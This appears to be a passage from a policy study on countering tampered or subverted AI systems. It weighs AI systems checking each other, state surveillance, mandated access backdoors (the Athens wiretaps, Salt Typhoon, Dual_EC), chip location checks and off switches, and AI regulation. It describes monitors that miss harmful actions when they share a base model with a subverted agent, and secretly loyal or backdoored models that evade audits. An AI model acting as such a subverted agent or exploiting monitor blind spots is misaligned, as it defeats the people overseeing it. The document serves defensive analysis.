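Hibbard proposes countering misuse by having good systems restrain bad ones. If 1% of systems are subverted, the other 99% have far more computing power, and AI systems can already help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers use them. This defence would help most against attacks that need many systems, because each system the defenders protect makes the attack harder. If one provider ran everything and an attacker subverted its model, there might be no good systems left to respond.

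Having many defending systems helps much less if one successful attack is enough. If they stop 99% of attempts, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds. The balance between attack and defence also depends on the kind of attack. Defenders can repair a software flaw everywhere before anyone exploits it, at least in hosted systems, but they can't make people immune to a new virus in the same way. Aguirre accepts that AGI could help with defence, but thinks countries that already have leading experts would gain less from wide release than their enemies would.

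The defending systems must also not share the weaknesses of the systems they check. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers. It overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. A checker built on the same base model as a subverted agent might likewise miss the agent's harmful actions, or follow the same hidden instruction when it reads the agent's messages.

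To stop a subverted system, a good one also has to be able to observe it and have the authority to intervene. A provider can arrange both on its own servers. But someone who has deliberately altered a private copy won't let anyone else's AI inspect it, so unless the law gave someone a right to inspect it, defenders could act only on what the copy does to other people's systems.

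## State surveillance and mandated access

A law could let officials inspect private copies of AI models, but only after finding them. A government might look for these copies, and for other signs of tampering, by monitoring large training runs, AI chips, the use of hosted models, agents' network traffic, or the people who run their own systems. It could also require developers to build in a way for officials to read from a system or control it. Such mandated access helps investigators, but an attacker who gains it can use it too.

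### What a state could watch

| What the state watches | What it could reveal | How early | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Who is building a powerful model, and how well they protect it | Before release | Cheap retraining, and most poison in the training data |
| AI chips | Smuggled or undeclared stocks | Before training starts | What a chip is computing, and chips that attackers rent |
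| Use of hosted models | People using a model to prepare an attack | During preparation | Open-weight models, and tampering by the provider |
| Agents' network traffic | A spreading worm, or files going to an unknown server | After the first infections | Harmful instructions in ordinary-looking messages |
| People who run their own systems | Retraining for harmful purposes | Possibly before any harm | Offline machines, and anyone who hides well |

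Watching large training runs would miss nearly everyone who alters an existing model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. O'Brien and colleagues' 17-hour retraining attack used at most about 1.2 × 10^20, some 80,000 times fewer.

Monitoring network traffic is more useful against worms. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infected assistants sent documents to the attacker's server. A network operator might notice many unrelated assistants contacting the same address, even if encryption hid the contents. AgentWorm's direct messages would be harder to spot because they travel through chat services that the agents already use.

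A state would need software on people's machines, or records of what they download and buy, to watch those who run their own AI systems. Download records alone reveal little, since a popular model family can have many millions of downloads a month. Software on every machine would reveal far more, including a great deal about people who have done nothing wrong.

A model with a secret loyalty could escape all five kinds of surveillance, because its training and traffic might look normal. The state would have to audit the model itself, and Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that such audits often fail.

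### Why rare tampering produces so many false alarms

Suppose a state scans 10 million agents, 10 of which an attacker has subverted. Its detector flags 99% of the subverted agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The scan produces about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so a flagged agent has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being subverted.

If b is the share of subverted systems, s is the chance that the detector flags one of them, and f is the chance that it flags a normal system, then

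P(subverted, given an alarm) = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

Here b is one in a million. For half the alarms to be true, f would also have to be about one in a million, which is 1,000 times lower than in the example. Nobody has shown that a detector for AI tampering is anywhere near that accurate, and Microsoft tested its backdoor scanner on far too few clean models to establish that.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. If it were equally accurate and fully independent, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 10 and keep nearly all the true ones. But an agent that does unusual legitimate work, such as testing a company's security, might well set off both detectors.

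The harm from a false alarm depends on how the state responds. Asking 10,000 owners to check their agents' configuration files would be a nuisance, but disabling those agents would shut down 1,000 harmless systems for every subverted one.

The same detector would work well against a large outbreak. If a worm had infected a million of the 10 million agents, the detector would raise about 990,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones. Mass scanning is therefore better suited to containing a worm that has already spread than to finding a few altered systems before an attack.

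### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for mass surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, physicists discover that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His argument for surveillance has five steps:

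1. If technology keeps developing, someone may discover an easy way for individuals to cause mass destruction with common materials.
2. A few people would use it whatever the cost to themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.
3. Other measures can't reliably stop them. Secrets leak, nobody can remove every common material, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die.
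4. Civilisation would then survive only if states could watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who began to prepare an attack.
5. Such a system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread within days, so states might have to build it in advance.

Bostrom sketches a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1% of world economic output.

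Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball and whether surveillance would be desirable overall. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, points out that his critics often overlook how conditional his claim is.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković questions the first two steps. He argues that Bostrom treats invention as largely random, and that researchers could instead map possible technologies in advance and steer away from the dangerous ones. AI developers already do something like this when they test a model for dangerous skills before release. But a map would have to be very complete to make surveillance unnecessary, and AI abilities can change within months, as AISI's hacking tests showed.

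Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule creates more would-be destroyers. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. If he is right, surveillance that became oppressive would increase the danger it was meant to prevent. But a novel is weak evidence for how large the effect is. Bostrom thinks that changing people's motives would give only partial protection, since a few remaining attackers could be enough.

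The fourth step has another weakness when applied to AI. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but the detector in the example above would flag a thousand. His system also relies on AI to decide which recordings people see, so someone who tampered with that AI could make it ignore their own side. Bostrom proposes that both AI and people monitor the officers, but that wouldn't protect the AI that sorts the recordings.

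### How attackers have used official ways in

Telephone networks provide the best evidence on mandated access, because many countries have long required phone companies to support wiretaps. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how intruders used this wiretapping capability to spy on the Greek government. The switches that Vodafone Greece bought from the Swedish company Ericsson contained software for copying calls to the police. But Vodafone hadn't bought the separate program that staff use to enter and record each wiretap request.

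In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, the intruders installed hidden software on three switches. It changed 29 blocks of the switches' program, started the call-copying function directly and sent the copies to phones the intruders controlled. They tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and activists.

An audit normally compares the active wiretaps with the recorded requests. Vodafone had no record of requests, and the hidden software removed itself from the list of running programs. The company began to investigate only in January 2005, when text messages failed to arrive, and Ericsson found the software in March. Vodafone then deleted it immediately, which probably warned the intruders. Greece fined the company €76 million, but nobody had identified the culprits when Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote.

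The Greek decree on wiretap procedures took effect two days after Vodafone ordered the deletion, so the feature was dangerous even before the company had begun using it. An access route in an AI system could be just as dangerous if its maker installed it everywhere but turned it on only in countries that required it.

The Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon later reached the wiretap systems of US phone companies. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires these companies to design their networks so that officials can conduct legal wiretaps. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reports that the group got into about 80 providers in the United States and abroad and accessed the communications of about 150 important people. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that the hackers had copied information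 that police had requested under court orders. Such information could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the United States was watching.

However, CALEA may not have made the break-ins easier. At two of the companies, investigators found that the hackers had been elsewhere in the network before they moved to the wiretap system. The networks were weak in other ways too. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that a June 2022 study for CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities", and that the agency kept the study from the public for four years.

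Attackers can also target the government's end of the access route. In 2026, the FBI told Congress that a breach of the networks it uses to manage wiretaps was a "major incident", according to Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). HSToday's *FBI Labels China-Linked Hack of Surveillance System a “Major Cyber Incident”* identifies the target as a system for monitoring which numbers a phone calls and receives calls from.

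### Dual_EC and the idea of a backdoor for one user

Some officials have hoped for a weakness that only their own side could exploit, which US intelligence agencies call NOBUS, for "nobody but us". Dual_EC, a random number generator that NIST made a standard in 2006, shows how such a weakness works and can fail.

Encryption relies on random numbers that outsiders can't predict. Dual_EC produces them from two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. It also keeps a secret number, s. At each step it outputs most of the first coordinate of sQ, then replaces s with the first coordinate of sP.

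Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. From one output, they can work out sQ by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. They then multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives them the next secret number, which lets them predict everything the generator will produce from then on. Nobody else has a practical way to find d from P and Q.

A Microsoft cryptographer drew attention to the problem with Dual_EC in 2007, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it deliberately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Juniper Backdoor Only Possible Because Of NSA's Own 'Dual EC' Backdoor*. The network equipment company Juniper had used Dual_EC in its security devices with its own value of Q. An intruder later replaced that value in Juniper's code and added no other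 code for this attack, as The Register (2015) explains. Another flaw leaked enough of the generator's output for the intruder to predict the rest.

Juniper announced the discovery in December 2015. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues analysed the software independently in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* and report that, as a result, an attacker could decrypt private network traffic just by listening to it. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) suggests that someone had taken over an existing backdoor and "changed the locks". If so, the existing backdoor had made the intruder's work much easier.

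Suspicion of the NSA has not always been justified. The agency also supplied unexplained "seed" numbers for the elliptic curves in a US standard adopted in 2000, which led some people to suspect a backdoor there too. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* reported that an internal Claude model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. This makes a backdoor in those curves much less plausible, but it doesn't affect the case against Dual_EC, because anyone can confirm that weakness from the mathematics. The NSA could have prevented about 25 years of doubt by publishing its method at the start.

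The cryptographer Bart Preneel lists the Greek, Juniper and Salt Typhoon cases as examples against building in access for the police (*The Ongoing Crypto Wars*, 2026), but they support his argument to different degrees. In the Greek case, the wiretap software made the intruders' work easier. Salt Typhoon is evidence that wiretap systems make a break-in more damaging, but weaker evidence that they cause one. No law required Juniper to use Dual_EC, so that case shows only that a stranger can take over a backdoor meant for someone else.

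### The general argument against mandated access

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, give three reasons to expect such problems wherever the law requires access to encrypted data:

- Companies would have to abandon good practices, such as deleting each encryption key after use so that a later theft doesn't expose old messages.
- Access features make software more complicated, and officials use them in secret, which makes it harder to test them and find flaws.
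- The keys that officials hold would be a very valuable target. Officials want quick access, so they couldn't store the keys offline or divide them among several holders.

When the NSA tested telephone switches built to comply with wiretap laws, it found security problems in every one, according to the paper. Governments had not published a detailed proposal to assess, so the paper's conclusions are about access in general. A narrow, well-tested design might be safer, but the NSA's tests suggest that even specialised manufacturers find one difficult to build.

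According to the paper, modern encryption often uses the same key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has changed it, so an official given the key to read messages could also forge them. This is especially important for AI agents. If the law gave police the key to the connection between an owner and an agent only so that they could read messages, anyone who stole it could give the agent orders in the owner's name.

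### Location checks and off switches in AI chips

Governments could also put controls in AI chips, since training a large model takes thousands of chips and few companies make them. The US Chip Security Act is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to track chips under the bill: inspecting buildings, having companies vouch for where their chips are, and having the chips respond to signals.

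In the usual design for the signal method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time t that this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = (300,000 km per second × t) / 2

A reply within 20 milliseconds proves that a chip is within 3,000 km of a server in Singapore, and so can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 km away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network could have caused the delay. Someone who extracted the chip's private key could also answer from another machine near the server. A smuggler who has the chips might be able to extract their keys, as the TEE.fail team did with similar ones.

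A remote off switch would go further. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) discusses chips that work only with a licence that must be renewed. A stolen chip would stop working when its licence ran out, even if it never went online. But if an attacker took over the licensing system, or its staff made a serious mistake, chips used by hospitals and power companies could stop working too.

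Designers could reduce this risk by limiting what the control can do. A location check doesn't need access to a chip's memory or the ability to turn the chip off. A licensing system could require several signatures. It could also let chips run slowly for some weeks after a licence expired, so that their owners had time to correct an error. Publishing the design would let outsiders look for flaws.

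Nvidia objected to off switches in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that they would damage trust in American technology and give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. He rejected the comparison with features for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those. His case is strong against a compulsory off switch but weaker against a check that can only report location. Even so, an attacker who broke into such a system would learn where the world's most powerful computers are.

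The industry has also questioned whether location checks would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could build them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment, Newsroom America reports. Even if Foster is right, the checks could still be insecure.

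In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited US proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of any. But a US law that required tracking would give foreign buyers a reason to ask similar questions, as Norway has about Chinese buses.

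The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that by 9 December it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. An amendment published in June by the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can verify whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. The Senate version allows only 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It also orders a study of further measures, including ways to verify what a chip is computing, and of their vulnerabilities. The government could later make those measures compulsory.

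Location checks would do little against most of the tampering that researchers have demonstrated. They might limit a hostile state's ability to train large models, but they can't show whether a chip in a legal data centre is running a backdoored model. Checks on what chips compute would come closer to detecting one, but they would let the state see everyone's work in much more detail.

### When the state, or a thief, misuses the access

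The harm from a stolen access route depends on what the route allows. If it only lets officials read data, a thief learns secrets, including whom the state suspects and which systems have unrepaired flaws. If it lets officials stop systems, the thief can cause an outage, and if it lets them change systems, the thief can subvert every system the route reaches.

Such a route also removes much of the benefit of having many holders. In the worked comparison, 100 holders with a shared flaw had a 0.5% chance each year of losing every system. If a law requires all of them to let the state change their systems, and an attacker has a 1% chance each year of capturing that route, the chance of total loss rises to about 1.5%. That is higher than the 1% for a single provider with no such route, and the holders would still have slower repairs and many small breaches. A single provider under the same law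 would have a total-loss risk of about 2%.

The attacker may be the state itself, or officials who ignore its laws. They wouldn't have to break in, and they might be able to forbid a provider from telling anyone about the access. The auditors, journalists and opposition politicians most likely to expose them could be among the people they watch. Their tampering might therefore last much longer than an outsider's. Such tampering would also make it easier for a leader to seize power with AI, as Davidson and colleagues fear.

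Bostrom acknowledges much of this. He warns that even an unused surveillance system carries the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a harmful ideology or interest group that captured a world government might never allow an alternative. He replies that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a crisis. That is possible, but the careful system could also become the worse one, since a government in a crisis would only have to remove the restrictions.

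His main safeguard is "structured transparency", under which several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use the system, and each user sees only the information they need. If any three of five bodies had to agree, and each had an independent 5% chance of being breached in a given year, the chance of at least three being breached that year would be about 0.1%. This calculation fails if one government appoints all five. Requiring several approvals also conflicts with the demand for quick access that Abelson and colleagues describe.

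### Narrower alternatives

A government can often act without permanent access to an AI system. When the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it used a legal order rather than an off switch. An order like this leaves a record, and the company can challenge the order in court. A foreign hacker could use a stolen key but not a legal order. However, an order works only on a provider within the government's reach.

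Providers can watch for misuse of their own hosted models and tell the authorities about serious cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company caught a group, which it believes worked for the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims, but a few attacks had already succeeded. Investigators could follow up suspicious accounts without the state reading everyone else's conversations. But the company still sees those conversations, and authorities cannot expect it to report tampering by its own leaders.

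Some methods reveal less about individual users. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024) uses a model to summarise conversations without personal details and group similar conversations. Analysts see only groups with a minimum number of users. Clio could reveal a worm affecting thousands of assistants, but the minimum would probably hide a lone attacker.

Attestation could let an inspector confirm, without seeing any conversations, that a provider is running the approved weights and system prompt, as long as the data centre's owner is honest.

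Sharing incident reports can end tampering sooner, as it did for the two Paperclip packages on PyPI. AI companies could also share malicious instructions, stolen credentials and the addresses of attackers' servers, usually without naming users. But a central list of unrepaired flaws would itself be a valuable target, so the body that keeps it should collect only the details others need to protect themselves.

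For some threats, the state can monitor a physical step in the attack instead of the AI. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for researchers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it at home. Someone with an altered open-weight model would then have to order the DNA for a virus from a company that checks its customers. The state would have to monitor far fewer people than if it watched everyone who runs a model, but this would not prevent attacks that are entirely digital.

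### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and to protect both the models and the machines they run on. It also allows the European Commission to demand access to a model to evaluate it, which is a narrower power than requiring a permanent connection. Since September 2026, the separate Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products, such as household robots, to report within 24 hours any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. Those reports should speed up repairs, but they also create a list of flaws that an attacker would want.

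China gives the state broader access. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that offer these services to the public to act against users who break the law and report them to the authorities. The companies must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. A 2021 rule requires makers of network products to report security flaws to the government within two days of learning about them. A government told this early can help repair a flaw, or exploit it before users install a fix.

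The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind for AI models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework amounts to compulsory licensing in practice.

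California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, deals with tampering more directly. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes as well as theft. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But an unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company that finds a backdoor before anyone is hurt may not have to report it.
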